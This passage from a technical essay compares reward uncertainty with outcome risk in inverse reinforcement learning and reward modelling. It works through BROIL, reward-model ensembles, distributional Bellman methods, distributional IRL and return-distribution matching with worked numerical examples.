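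Outcome risk doesn't have this difficulty because adding a constant to its one reward function shifts every outcome equally. If the robot adds 100 to every value in the vase example, sending the vase brings 110 or 50 and keeping it at home brings 103. CVaR at q = 0.2 rises from −20 to 80 for sending and from 3 to 103 for keeping, so the gap is still 23. Changing the scale of the rewards also preserves CVaR's ranking, and it preserves entropic risk's ranking if the designer rescales b to match.

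### What the evidence leaves open

Adding a constant to the reward at every step is a special case of potential shaping. It raises every return by the same amount if all runs last equally long. With a discount factor of 0.95 and runs that never end, adding 1 per step adds 20 to every return. If the agent can end a run early, however, adding a constant can change which behavior is best. With a reward of −1 per step, the owner wants the robot to finish quickly, but if the robot adds 2 to every step, it gets a higher return by taking longer. Skalse and colleagues therefore require the potential to be zero in terminal states.

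Skalse and colleagues prove that even complete knowledge of someone's preferences between gambles doesn't determine the zero or scale of their reward function, so the 0 and 1 in the standard gamble are a convention.

The scale depends on how consistent the learner assumes the person to be, because the Boltzmann likelihood contains only the product of β and the action value. Under hypothesis 1, an owner with β = 1 chooses X over Y 73% of the time. An owner with β = 0.05 who values X at 100 and Y at 80 would choose X just as often. If the robot uses these larger values for hypothesis 1 but keeps hypothesis 2 unchanged, the mean is 50 for X and 45 for Y. Even a risk-neutral robot then switches to X, so a mismatch of scale is worse than a mismatch of constants, which harms only planners that care about spread.

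A learner that assumes the same β under every hypothesis can infer the scale of the rewards from how often the person picks the worse option. If it gets β wrong, it multiplies every hypothesis's rewards by the same factor, unless the prior favours a particular scale. A shared factor doesn't change rankings by the mean or CVaR. But Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, in which every comparison recurs many times.

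### Fixing a norm or a reference state

Brown and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features and scale each sampled weight vector to length 1, reasoning that scaling a reward function doesn't affect the optimal policy. That is true of a single reward function, but applying the rule across several means assuming that the weights are equally large overall under every hypothesis, and it makes the result depend on the units of the features. Suppose one hypothesis is that the owner cares only about boxes of letters, at 1 per box, and another is that they care only about floor space, at 1 per square metre. If the designer counts single letters instead, with 100 to a box, the first hypothesis has a weight of 0.01 per letter. Rescaling raises that weight to 1, which makes a box worth 100 instead of 1.

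A norm doesn't set a zero either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered this problem in inverse reward design, where the reward is also a weighted sum of features. Whether dirt or grass gets the feature value 0 is arbitrary, but switching them adds a different constant to the reward under each set of weights. They prove that this leaves the posterior unchanged, because each constant shifts the reward of every behaviour equally and the likelihood only compares behaviours. It does change the worst-case plan. If all of one action's features are 0, that action scores 0 under every sampled reward function, and the planner chooses it over a second action unless the second is better under all of them. They conclude that "rewards are not absolute, they are relative" and need a reference point.

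They tried three reference points:

- *The starting state.* If its features are zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- *The average features from training.* An uncertain robot then tries to reproduce what it would have encountered in the training environment.
- *The other available trajectories.* The robot subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all trajectories, which roughly corrects for how much reward the environment offers under each hypothesis.

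In a preliminary comparison, the training features worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route around the lava. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation, since a robot that starts on a railway line, for example, should not treat staying put as the safe default.

Some preference data can supply the zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that if β is known, Boltzmann comparisons between pieces of trajectories, including an empty piece with a return of 0, determine the reward of every possible transition. In effect, the person compares events with nothing happening as well as with each other.

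### Subtracting a baseline

BROIL can score a policy by its margin over the demonstrator instead of its return:

margin under R = ρ(π, R) − ρ(demonstrator, R)

The method then applies the same combination of mean and CVaR to the margins. Brown and colleagues call this the baseline-regret form and the original version the robust form. The learner usually has only recordings of the demonstrator, so it sums the discounted features in each recording, averages the sums, and applies each hypothesis's weights to the average. Subtracting the baseline lowers every policy's mean by the same amount, so at λ = 1 the two forms choose the same policy.

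Any constant that belongs to a hypothesis appears in both terms of the margin and cancels. (With potential shaping, the constant depends on the starting state, so the demonstrator and the learner must start from the same states, or equally often from each.) The choice of baseline still matters, as X and Y show:

| Subtracted under each hypothesis | X | Y | CVaR of X, q = 0.5 | CVaR of Y, q = 0.5 | Choice |
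|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, 0 | 4, 10 | 0 | 4 | Y |
| Nothing, with 100 added under hypothesis 2 | 5, 100 | 4, 110 | 5 | 4 | X |
| The value of X | 0, 0 | −1, 10 | 0 | −1 | X |
| The value of Y | 1, −10 | 0, 0 | −10 | 0 | Y |
| The value of the better action | 0, −10 | −1, 0 | −10 | −1 | Y |

The last three rows stay the same whatever constants the robot adds. But a cautious robot chooses whichever action serves as the baseline, because that action's margin is certain to be 0. If the demonstrator did X, the robot does X too, giving up a possible gain of 10 to avoid a possible loss of 1. That may be reasonable when the demonstrator is competent, and Brown and colleagues recommend regret for cases with a good baseline.

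Comparing with the better action avoids this bias. This comparison requires the best achievable return under every hypothesis, which the sampler has already computed because it solves the planning problem for each reward function it considers. But scale remains a problem. If hypothesis 1's values are multiplied by 20, the last row's margins become 0 and −10 for X, and −20 and 0 for Y, and the robot switches to X.

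### The unexplored red cells

Brown and colleagues also tried the baseline-regret form in their experiment with the white and red grid, using the same 2,000 sampled reward functions. The exit was in the bottom right corner and the discount factor was 0.95. The demonstration showed a preference for leaving but didn't cover the states at the top right, where the shortest way out led through red cells.

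At λ = 0, the robust policy took a shortcut through the red cell on the far right, while the baseline-regret policy avoided all red cells. As λ rose, the baseline-regret policy became more likely to take a shortcut.

A small calculation shows why caution could lead to either route. Suppose the shortcut crosses one red cell and two white ones, while the detour, which the demonstrator would take, crosses six white ones. There are two equally likely hypotheses, each with a weight vector of length 1, and no discounting.

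| | White −0.7, red −0.714 | White −0.1, red −0.995 | CVaR at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the shortcut | −2.11 | −1.20 | −2.11 |
| Return of the detour | −4.20 | −0.60 | −4.20 |
| Margin of the shortcut over the demonstrator | 2.09 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Margin of the detour over the demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robust form concentrates on the first hypothesis, where every cell has a large penalty and a short route reduces the total penalty most. The baseline-regret form concentrates on the second, where the shortcut does worse than the demonstrator. With these numbers, the baseline-regret policy takes the shortcut once λ exceeds about 0.44.

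An arbitrary constant can't explain this disagreement. The run ends at the exit, so adding a constant to every cell's reward would change how eager the demonstrator was to leave, and the demonstration is evidence of that eagerness. The exit therefore supplies a zero. The robust form protects against a low total reward, while the baseline-regret form protects against doing worse than the demonstrator. The scale, however, came from the norm. Brown and colleagues also set β to 10, low enough for the posterior to allow for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator, and the robust policy departed from the demonstration in one state. With a much larger β, it copied all the demonstrator's actions.

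They compared these policies with two earlier methods. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is risk-neutral, reproduces the demonstrator's average feature totals while keeping behaviour as random as possible. It sometimes cut through red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. LPAL, the worst-case method from 2008, avoided red cells but sometimes finished late because it also acted very randomly.

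LPAL already has a common zero because it also measures performance against the demonstrator. Its weakness is that it ignores the posterior and considers every reward function whose weights are small enough, including ones that contradict the demonstration. If the policy's feature totals differ from the demonstrator's, at least one of these reward functions penalises the difference, so LPAL can do no better than match the totals exactly. The original version assumed that the designer knew which features were good, which would have let it outperform the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues removed that assumption because their learner had to infer which features were good, so their comparison shows BROIL's advantage over a weaker version of LPAL.

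### Ensembles of reward models

The same problem affects language models. A *reward model* is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt, and developers usually train it on people's choices between two responses. The standard likelihood, the Bradley–Terry model, is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1, so it depends only on the difference between the two scores. To estimate reward uncertainty, researchers train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and use the spread of their scores.

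Each member of the ensemble can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt and fit the choices equally well. If one member scores two responses 1 and −1 and another scores them 101 and 99, both score the first response 2 higher, but the standard deviation of each response's score across the two members is about 71. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that the median and minimum across members are meaningless if the members' constants differ.

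Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much this matters. They trained ten reward models in the same way and scored pairs of responses from a benchmark on a scale from 1 to 20. The table gives the average variance across the ten models.

| Type of prompt | Variance of the preferred response's score | Variance of the difference between the two scores |
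|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the models' errors on the two responses were independent and equally large, the second column would be about twice the first. On reasoning prompts it is about a fiftieth of the first, so nearly all the spread in the scores is irrelevant to which response is better. On chat prompts, much more of the disagreement is about how the two responses compare. A system that only chooses between responses to the same prompt could use the spread of the differences and ignore the constants that each model adds to both scores.

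The usual remedy is to pull the members towards a common origin during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. Scores of 101 and 99 then move towards 1 and −1, which fit the choices equally well. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook, because arbitrary constant offsets can inflate the standard deviation. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes it for the same reason.

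The penalty makes ensemble members comparable on one prompt, but it centres both a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones on zero. Comparisons within a prompt don't show how answers to different prompts compare in quality. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses don't have this problem, as Eisenstein and colleagues note. The penalty also applies only to training pairs, so the members may still have different zeros on unfamiliar prompts. Nor does it give them a common scale. When a prompt has three or more responses, every pair of scores can sum to zero only if all the scores are zero, so the penalty also shrinks the differences that the ensemble is supposed to measure.

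How much centring an ensemble needs may depend on the rest of its training. *RewardUQ* tuned the strength of the centring penalty for ensembles built on ten base models and selected zero for three of them. All three also had a penalty that kept each member's parameters near their starting values, which may have been enough to limit the drift.

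## What distributional methods learn and what Bayesian methods learn

The reward models in an ensemble disagree because the training data do not fully determine the reward function. *Distributional methods* also produce a spread of values instead of a single number, but this spread describes how the return varies from one run to the next. The two spreads respond differently to more data and add up differently over a long task, so a method that represents both with one distribution can misjudge a risk by a large factor.

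### The distributional Bellman equation

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on Bellman's equation, which splits the value of an action into the immediate reward and the discounted value of whatever follows:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a)] + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, removed the averages and kept the random quantities:

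Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Z(s′, a′)

Z is the random return, and the equals sign means the two sides have the same probability distribution. Suppose the robot sends two vases, one after the other, with the usual courier, and γ is 0.9. Discounting turns the second vase's possible returns of 10 and −50 into 9 and −45, and the robot adds these to the possible rewards from the first. The total is 19 with probability 0.81, −35 or −41 with probability 0.09 each, and −95 with probability 0.01. The ordinary equation would give only the mean, 7.6.

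Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, an algorithm can approach the true return distribution by repeatedly applying the distributional Bellman equation to an initial guess, because each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If the algorithm improves its policy at the same time, the means still converge but the distributions may not. For example, one action might always return 0, while another returns slightly more than 1 or slightly more than −1 with equal probability. The means are almost equal, so a tiny error can make the algorithm switch actions and replace one distribution with a very different one.

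A computer can't store an arbitrary distribution, so *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) approximates the distribution for each state and action with N equally likely values. With N = 10, the values for sending one vase are one −50 and nine 10s. The mean of all ten is 4, and the mean of the lowest two, which is CVaR at q = 0.2, is −20.

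The algorithm learns these numbers by quantile regression. Each number has its own level τ, running from 0.05 to 0.95 when N = 10, and should settle where a share τ of the returns falls below it. When a sampled return is higher than the current number, the algorithm raises the number by a small step times τ, and when the return is lower, it lowers the number by the same step times 1 − τ. (Dabney and colleagues swap the two weights in their verbal description, but their formula has them as given here.) For τ = 0.05, a return below the number moves it nineteen times as far as a return above it, so the movements balance when 5% of returns fall below. The agent can learn before a return is complete by adding the reward it has just received to γ times each of the numbers for the next state and action, and treating the sums as sampled returns.

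On a set of Atari games, a smoothed version of this algorithm had a median score 33% higher than that of Bellemare and colleagues' C51 algorithm. Both algorithms choose the action with the highest mean, so caution can't explain their good scores. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists possible reasons, including more stable gradients and the benefit of training a network on many related predictions. A designer who wants a cautious agent has to add a rule such as CVaR.

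### More data

After 100 recorded deliveries, the robot can estimate the mean return from sending a vase with a standard error of about 1.8. After 10,000 deliveries, the standard error falls to 0.18. The standard deviation of a single return is 18 in both cases, because the courier still breaks one vase in ten. More data therefore makes the learned return distribution more accurate but not narrower. *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the estimation error as a separate, statistical uncertainty in any return distribution estimated from limited data.

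The early vocabulary obscures this distinction. Bellemare and colleagues called the distribution of returns the "value distribution", although they stressed that it describes randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) prefers the later name, "return distribution", because a value is already an average over outcomes, so a distribution over values represents epistemic uncertainty. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how to sample from a distribution over values when the transition probabilities are unknown, by drawing a model of the world, computing the return distribution under that model, and taking its mean. When the reward function is unknown instead, the learner draws a reward function, as BROIL does when it computes an expected return for each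 sampled reward function.

A posterior over reward functions narrows as evidence comes in. In the letters example, the value of throwing out a box has a standard deviation of 30 before the robot has any evidence. It falls to 18 after the owner throws out one box, to 6.6 after two and to 2.2 after three. The standard deviation can approach zero only because the two hypotheses predict different behaviour.

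*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves that an agent can make arbitrarily bad decisions if it uses a return distribution as though it were a posterior. The proof concerns Thompson sampling, an exploration method in which an agent draws one possibility from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. Suppose a second courier breaks three vases in ten, so that sending a vase is worth −8 on average and keeping it is worth 3. A robot that samples from the return distribution will draw +10 seven times in ten and send the vase whenever it does, no matter how many breakages it has seen. It would still send seven vases in ten if a breakage were worth −5,000 instead of −50. A robot that sampled a breakage rate from its posterior would stop sending vases once the posterior had narrowed around 0.3.

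Uncertainty about the mean also fails as a measure of outcome risk. A robot that used it this way would consider the first courier almost perfectly safe after 10,000 deliveries.

### One draw per step or one per task

A distributional model of rewards draws a new reward each time the agent takes a step. A Bayesian learner draws one reward function and keeps it for the whole task, because the person holds the same reward function throughout. Suppose the reward at each step has a standard deviation of 1, the discount factor is 0.95 and the task never ends. If the draws are independent, their variances add:

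variance of the return = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²) = 10.3

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 3.2. If the learner instead has the reward wrong by the same amount at every step, the errors themselves add:

standard deviation of the return = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ) = 20

This is the same difference as between the hundred vases and the hundred boxes of letters, with discounting added. One error shared by every step is an extreme form of uncertainty about a reward function. If the errors in different states are independent and the agent never returns to a state, its return has the same spread as if each step's error were drawn afresh. If the agent alternates between two states, the same two errors recur, so the spread is much closer to the shared case.

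| How the rewards vary | Standard deviation of the return, γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh draw at every step | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| One draw for each of two states, visited in turn | 14.1 | 70.7 |
| One draw shared by all steps | 20 | 100 |

If the returns are normally distributed with mean 0 and γ = 0.95, CVaR at q = 0.05 is −6.6 for fresh draws and −41 for a shared draw. A robot that chooses by CVaR would reject a safe alternative worth −10 in the first case and take it in the second.

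A designer therefore can't put the posterior's spread at each step into the distributional Bellman equation. Bellemare and colleagues assume that the current reward is independent of the return that follows. An error shared by all steps breaks this assumption, because if the current reward is lower than expected, the later ones will be lower too. The equation would give a standard deviation of 3.2 when the correct value is 20. The learner has to solve the equation separately for each sampled reward function and then compare the results. Similarly, *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a posterior over quantile networks to split variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

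### Learning a reward distribution from demonstrations

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Feiyang Wu, Ye Zhao and Anqi Wu, ICML 2026) applies distributional methods to inferring rewards. In its model, the reward for a given state and action is random, which can describe ordinary outcome risk. If the robot's state doesn't record whether the vase arrived, the reward for handing it to the courier is sometimes 10 and sometimes −50. Wu and colleagues give the examples of robots that handle fragile objects and animals whose dopamine response to the same behaviour varies. They also mention noisy human judgements as a source of random reward, but those would be choice noise.

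Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's expected return is at least as high as the learner's. Wu and colleagues extend this comparison to the whole return distribution, using *first-order stochastic dominance*. One distribution dominates another if, for every threshold, it is no more likely to fall below it. Anyone who prefers higher returns to lower ones will then prefer the dominant distribution, or at least not mind getting it, whatever their risk attitude. The loss measures how far the demonstrator's returns are from dominating the learner's:

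loss = the average, over all levels v from 0 to 1, of max(0, learner's quantile at v − demonstrator's quantile at v)

Suppose the demonstrator keeps the vase for a guaranteed 3 and the learner's current policy sends it. The learner's quantile function is −50 over the lowest tenth of quantile levels and 10 over the rest, so it exceeds the demonstrator's by 7 over nine tenths of the levels. The loss is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, although the means differ by only 1.

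This criterion is strict because, under the true rewards, a cautious choice doesn't dominate a gamble that a bolder person would take. The loss against this learner could reach zero only if the learned reward for a safe arrival fell to 3 or less. Wu and colleagues' method can avoid this distortion by making the learner cautious too.

The algorithm alternates between updating the rewards and updating the policy. For each state and action, a neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution of rewards, and optionally a skew. The training objective is the dominance loss plus a penalty for departing from a prior, typically a standard normal distribution. To estimate the dominance loss, the algorithm draws a new reward at every step of each run, adds up the discounted rewards to get the run's return, and sorts the returns to find their quantiles.

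To update the policy, Wu and colleagues maximise a *distortion risk measure*, a weighted average of the return's quantiles. Ideally, the update would concentrate on the levels where the learner is ahead of the demonstrator, but they consider this intractable. A higher value on one such measure is a weaker requirement than dominance, which implies a higher value on all of them. In their main experiments, the measure is CVaR at q = 0.05. Quantile regression estimates the return distribution, and the policy chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula with CVaR in place of the mean. The method therefore assumes a cautious demonstrator, whereas the likelihood that Bayesian methods normally use assumes a risk-neutral one.

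Wu and colleagues prove that, under several smoothness assumptions, the updates approach a point where small changes no longer improve the reward objective. The proof doesn't show that the rewards at that point resemble the demonstrator's.

### Variance inferred from avoidance

The first test used a 5 × 5 grid with goals in the two right-hand corners, equally far from the starting cell. The bottom goal gave a reliable reward, and the reward at the top goal followed a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. A risk-averse agent supplied ten trajectories, nine of which ended at the reliable goal. The method identified both goals and assigned a variance to the top one. A Bayesian baseline recovered the mean rewards reasonably well, apart from some spurious high values in the lower-left corner, but did not recover the variance.

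The demonstrations contained only states and actions, so the learner never saw a reward vary. It inferred the variance from the agent's avoidance of the top goal, and this inference depends on the assumption that the agent was risk-averse. Suppose the reliable goal is worth 1 and choices follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. CVaR at q = 0.05 of a normal distribution is its mean minus 2.06 standard deviations, so the top goal is worth −1.06 to such an agent, which would choose the reliable goal 89% of the time. Other combinations predict the same choices:

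| Assumed rule for valuing the top goal | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Chance of choosing the reliable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at q = 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 89% |
| CVaR at q = 0.05 | 0 | 0.52 | 89% |
| CVaR at q = 0.5 | 1 | 2.58 | 89% |
| Mean | −1.06 | any | 89% |

Even if the learner knows that the agent uses CVaR at q = 0.05, these choices determine only one combination of the mean and the standard deviation. The learner has to rely on the prior to choose among the pairs of values that fit. Of these pairs, a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.69 has the lowest penalty for departing from a standard normal distribution. More trajectories of the same kind would not determine the two values separately.

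Each hypothesis in the Bayesian method assigns one fixed number to each state and action. The spread of the posterior therefore measures the learner's uncertainty about that number, not how much the reward varies, although Wu and colleagues regard the missing variance as a failure of the method. A learner can be very unsure of the number for a reward that never varies, and almost certain of the mean of a reward that varies a great deal.

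The restriction comes from the hypotheses, not from Bayes' rule. A Bayesian learner could use a likelihood based on CVaR and hypotheses that each specify a mean and a standard deviation for the top goal. With enough trajectories, its posterior would concentrate on the combinations that predict the observed choices, including those in the first two rows of the table, and would stay spread out among them. The posterior would give both an estimate of the reward's variance and the learner's uncertainty about that estimate.

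### A posterior or a random reward

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues distinguish a distribution of rewards from "just a posterior over parameters", but their derivation treats the network's distribution as both. They define the likelihood of the demonstrations as proportional to exp(−loss), describe the network's distribution as an approximation to the posterior, and average the loss over rewards drawn from it. In a Bayesian calculation, each draw would be a complete reward function with its own loss, whereas their procedure draws new rewards at every step and computes the loss from returns that include them.

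This changes what the objective favors. Suppose every state and action has the same standard normal reward distribution, as it does under the prior. With fresh draws, the demonstrator's and the learner's returns then have the same distribution whatever actions they take, as long as their runs are equally long. The loss and the penalty are both zero, so the objective is at its minimum before the learner has learned anything. With one reward function per task, the learner would do better than the demonstrator under some of the draws, and the average loss would be positive. In the experiments, training does move away from the prior, but the stated objective doesn't explain why.

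The network's distribution also doesn't narrow as a posterior should. Under the Boltzmann likelihood, every observed choice contributes another factor, so the evidence eventually outweighs the prior. The dominance loss measures the gap between two distributions, which doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations, so a thousand demonstrations would count no more against the prior than ten. Wu and colleagues also drop the likelihood's normalising constant because they say it doesn't depend on the reward, which is not true in general. When the owner refused to send the vase, the robot's only evidence came from this constant.

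A spread that doesn't shrink with more data is appropriate when rewards are random. But a robot that treated this spread as reward uncertainty would in effect assume that a new reward function is drawn at every step. If all steps share the same error, the robot would understate the standard deviation of the return by a factor of about six at γ = 0.95.

### Dopamine in mice

The second test used dopamine measurements that the learner did not receive. In an earlier neuroscience study, researchers had recorded the movements of mice exploring an arena without any explicit reward, along with the dopamine level in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain. A simulated agent that received the average dopamine level as its reward had reproduced the mice's transitions from one movement to the next. Wu and colleagues took 159 sequences of ten kinds of movement, such as grooming and sniffing.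 They treated each movement as a state and the next movement as the action, and inferred rewards from the sequences alone.

With a skewed reward distribution, the inferred mean rewards had a correlation of around 0.3 with mean dopamine levels, higher than single-number rewards achieved. The inferred distributions were also closer to the dopamine distributions than the Bayesian baseline's were.

A correlation of 0.3 means that the inferred rewards account for about 9% of the variation in mean dopamine. Closeness in shape is harder to interpret. Behaviour doesn't determine the zero or scale of a reward, so the distance between the two distributions depends on how the researchers put them on a common scale. They also chose a skewed family because they already knew that dopamine signals are asymmetric. They describe the signals as left-skewed when they explain this choice, but as often right-skewed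 when they report the results. The default risk measure implies that a mouse judges what to do next by the worst 5% of its possible returns, and the researchers give no separate evidence for this.

### Simulated robots

In the control benchmarks, three simulated robots received random penalties for unsafe movement. For example, HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, lost 70 points with probability 0.1 at each step on which it exceeded a speed limit. Wu and colleagues trained experts to maximise CVaR and collected ten trajectories from them. They compared their method with behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward, and with two methods that assume a risk-neutral demonstrator. The scores are averages over five training runs:

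| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional inverse reinforcement learning | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE (risk-neutral) | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Offline ML-IRL (risk-neutral) | 826 | 192 | 240 |
| The expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

An appendix gives the method's HalfCheetah score as 3,540, the same as the expert's. The method recovers good policies from very little data. The comparison doesn't show whether the reward distribution is responsible, because the two risk-neutral methods also had the wrong model of the demonstrator's risk attitude. Offline ML-IRL was at a further disadvantage because its model of the environment came from data that didn't match the new experts.

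In another experiment on HalfCheetah, the score depended heavily on the assumed risk attitude. It was 3,540 with CVaR at q = 0.05, 2,851 at q = 0.9, which is close to risk neutrality, and 445 with a strongly risk-seeking measure. Wu and colleagues conclude that the exact measure is unimportant as long as it is not too far from the demonstrator's preference. They knew that preference because they had trained the demonstrators, but someone observing a person or a mouse would have to estimate it. They list learning the risk measure from demonstrations as future work.

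They also removed parts of the method one at a time, again on HalfCheetah but with a skewed reward distribution. In the table, the critic is the part of the method that estimates returns, and scores run from 0 for the worst version to 1 for the best.

| Reward | Critic | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Quantiles | Dominance | 1.00 |
| Distribution | Mean only | Dominance | 0.67 |
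| Distribution | Mean only | Mean matching | 0.33 |
| Distribution | Quantiles | Mean matching | 0.22 |
| Single number | Mean only | Mean matching | 0.22 |
| Single number | Quantiles | Mean matching | 0.00 |

Wu and colleagues equate the version that scored 0.33 with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. That version differs from the full method in both the critic and the loss, and a critic that learns only averages presumably can't give the policy a CVaR to maximise. Changing only the loss and keeping the quantile critic is a cleaner comparison, and it lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.22. This is good evidence that the dominance loss helps to imitate a cautious expert, but not evidence against Bayesian inference, because the version that scored 0.33 still draws a fresh reward at each step instead of keeping a set of reward functions that each apply to the whole task. The score of 0.67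 is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.31.

Wu and colleagues claim only that their method finds a reward distribution compatible with the demonstrations, given the prior, the chosen family of distributions and the preference for dominance. They don't claim that it recovers a unique true reward. They acknowledge that they treat the rewards for different states and actions as independent, which ignores spatial and temporal dependencies. This may be tolerable for random events, but less so for reward uncertainty, where errors are usually shared across states and actions.

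### Matching the return distribution

If the reward function is known, a learner can copy a demonstrator's outcome risk without inferring where it comes from. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) looks for a policy whose return distribution is as close as possible to the demonstrator's in Wasserstein distance, which is the average absolute gap between the two distributions' quantiles. If the demonstrator keeps the vase and the learner sends it, the distance is 0.1 × 53 + 0.9 × 7 = 11.6. The dominance loss counted only the second term, 6.3, because it ignores quantile levels where the learner's return is lower than the demonstrator's. If the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, the learner's mean return is within ε of the demonstrator's, and its CVaR at level q is within ε/q.

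Standard imitation methods look for a policy that depends only on the current state and the time step. Such a policy can reproduce any demonstrator's average behaviour, but not always the return distribution, because people may choose differently when they have already earned a lot, as in the wallet example. Lazzati and Metelli construct a three-step problem in which every policy based only on state and step is at least 0.5 away from the demonstrator's distribution. They prove that a policy can match the distribution if it also depends on the total reward so far. If the learner takes each action as often as the demonstrator does at each state, step and running total, its return distribution is exactly the same. As in their work on utility functions, they round to a grid, and the error this adds is at most the number of steps times the grid spacing.

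Their first algorithm, RS-BC, estimates these frequencies by counting. Their second, RS-KT, also needs the transition probabilities. It estimates the demonstrator's return distribution from the demonstrations, then uses a linear program to find the policy whose return distribution is closest to it. The number of demonstrations it needs doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

They tested the algorithms on 50 randomly generated problems with five steps, two states and two actions, in which the demonstrator's choices depended on the past. After 10,000 trajectories, the average distance from the demonstrator's return distribution was 0.005 for RS-BC, 0.011 for RS-KT and 0.068 for both standard methods. Plain behaviour cloning had already reached 0.076 after 80 trajectories, so more data hardly helped. When the demonstrator's choices depended only on the current state and step, behaviour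 cloning did best, with a distance of 0.003.

With 300 states and five actions, RS-BC's return distribution was still 0.166 away from the demonstrator's after 10,000 trajectories. Lazzati and Metelli didn't run RS-KT on these larger problems because its linear program would have taken too long. They measured only its first stage, which estimates the demonstrator's return distribution, and the estimate was within 0.043 after 300 trajectories. If the linear program were solved exactly, the final policy's return distribution would be at most twice as far away as the estimate.

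These algorithms imitate a risk attitude without identifying it. A robot that has matched the returns its owner gets with one courier hasn't learned a utility function or risk measure that it could apply to another courier. But it also avoids the ambiguity about the variance in the grid, because it doesn't have to decide whether the owner's caution comes from the reward function or from a dislike of gambling.

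When the reward function is unknown, Lazzati and Metelli ask the learner to match the demonstrator's return distribution under every possible reward function. Each reward function applies to the whole run and has its own pair of return distributions, so outcome risk and reward uncertainty stay separate. They prove that when the transition probabilities are known, the number of demonstrations required is only polynomial in the size of the problem, but they have no practical algorithm for finding the policy.

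## Weighing both risks in one objective

To choose an action, a robot that keeps a separate return distribution for every reward hypothesis must reduce those distributions to a single score per action. It averages over outcomes and over hypotheses, and it can adjust for risk at either stage. The order of these operations determines which risk lowers an action's score.

### Splitting the variance

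The variance of an action's return, taken over everything the robot doesn't know, has two parts:

Var(return) = E[Var(return | R)] + Var(E[return | R])

The first part, the average of the variances within each reward hypothesis, measures outcome risk. The second, the variance of the hypotheses' expected returns, measures reward uncertainty. Sending the vase and throwing out the letters both had a variance of 324, but the vase's variance is all outcome risk and the letters' is all reward uncertainty.

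Many actions involve both outcome risk and reward uncertainty. Suppose the robot sends a vase with the usual courier but thinks a breakage is equally likely to be worth −50 or −100 to the owner. The variances within the two hypotheses are 324 and 1,089, which average 706.5. The expected returns are 4 and −1, and their variance is only 6.25, so reward uncertainty makes up less than 1% of the total variance. If the robot sends a hundred vases that break independently, the variance from outcome risk grows a hundredfold, to 70,650. The variance from reward uncertainty grows ten-thousandfold, to 62,500, and is now 47% of the total. Reward uncertainty that is negligible for one vase can therefore be too large to ignore for a hundred.

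### The coin and the niece

In the earlier vase example, the owner wants to give the vase to one of two nieces, and each is equally likely to be the intended one. Action X is to flip a coin and give the vase to whichever niece it picks. Whichever niece the owner intends, X brings a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. Action Y is to give the vase to the older niece, which brings 10 for certain if she is the intended one and 0 for certain if she is not. Both actions have a mean reward of 5 and a variance of 25, but the variance comes entirely from outcome risk for X and entirely from reward uncertainty for Y.

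Let the robot be cautious, with a square-root utility function. It can apply the function in at least three places:

| What the robot averages over the hypotheses | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected utility of the return | 1.58 | 1.58 | Tie |
| The utility of the expected return | 2.24 | 1.58 | X |
| The certainty equivalent of the return | 2.5 | 5 | Y |

In the first row, a return of 10 has a utility of √10 ≈ 3.16 and a return of 0 has a utility of 0. Each return occurs half the time with either action, so both actions score 1.58.

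In the second row, the robot averages over outcomes before it applies the utility function. X becomes a sure 5 under each hypothesis, with a utility of √5 = 2.24. Y stays at 10 or 0, depending on the hypothesis. This rule penalises only reward uncertainty.

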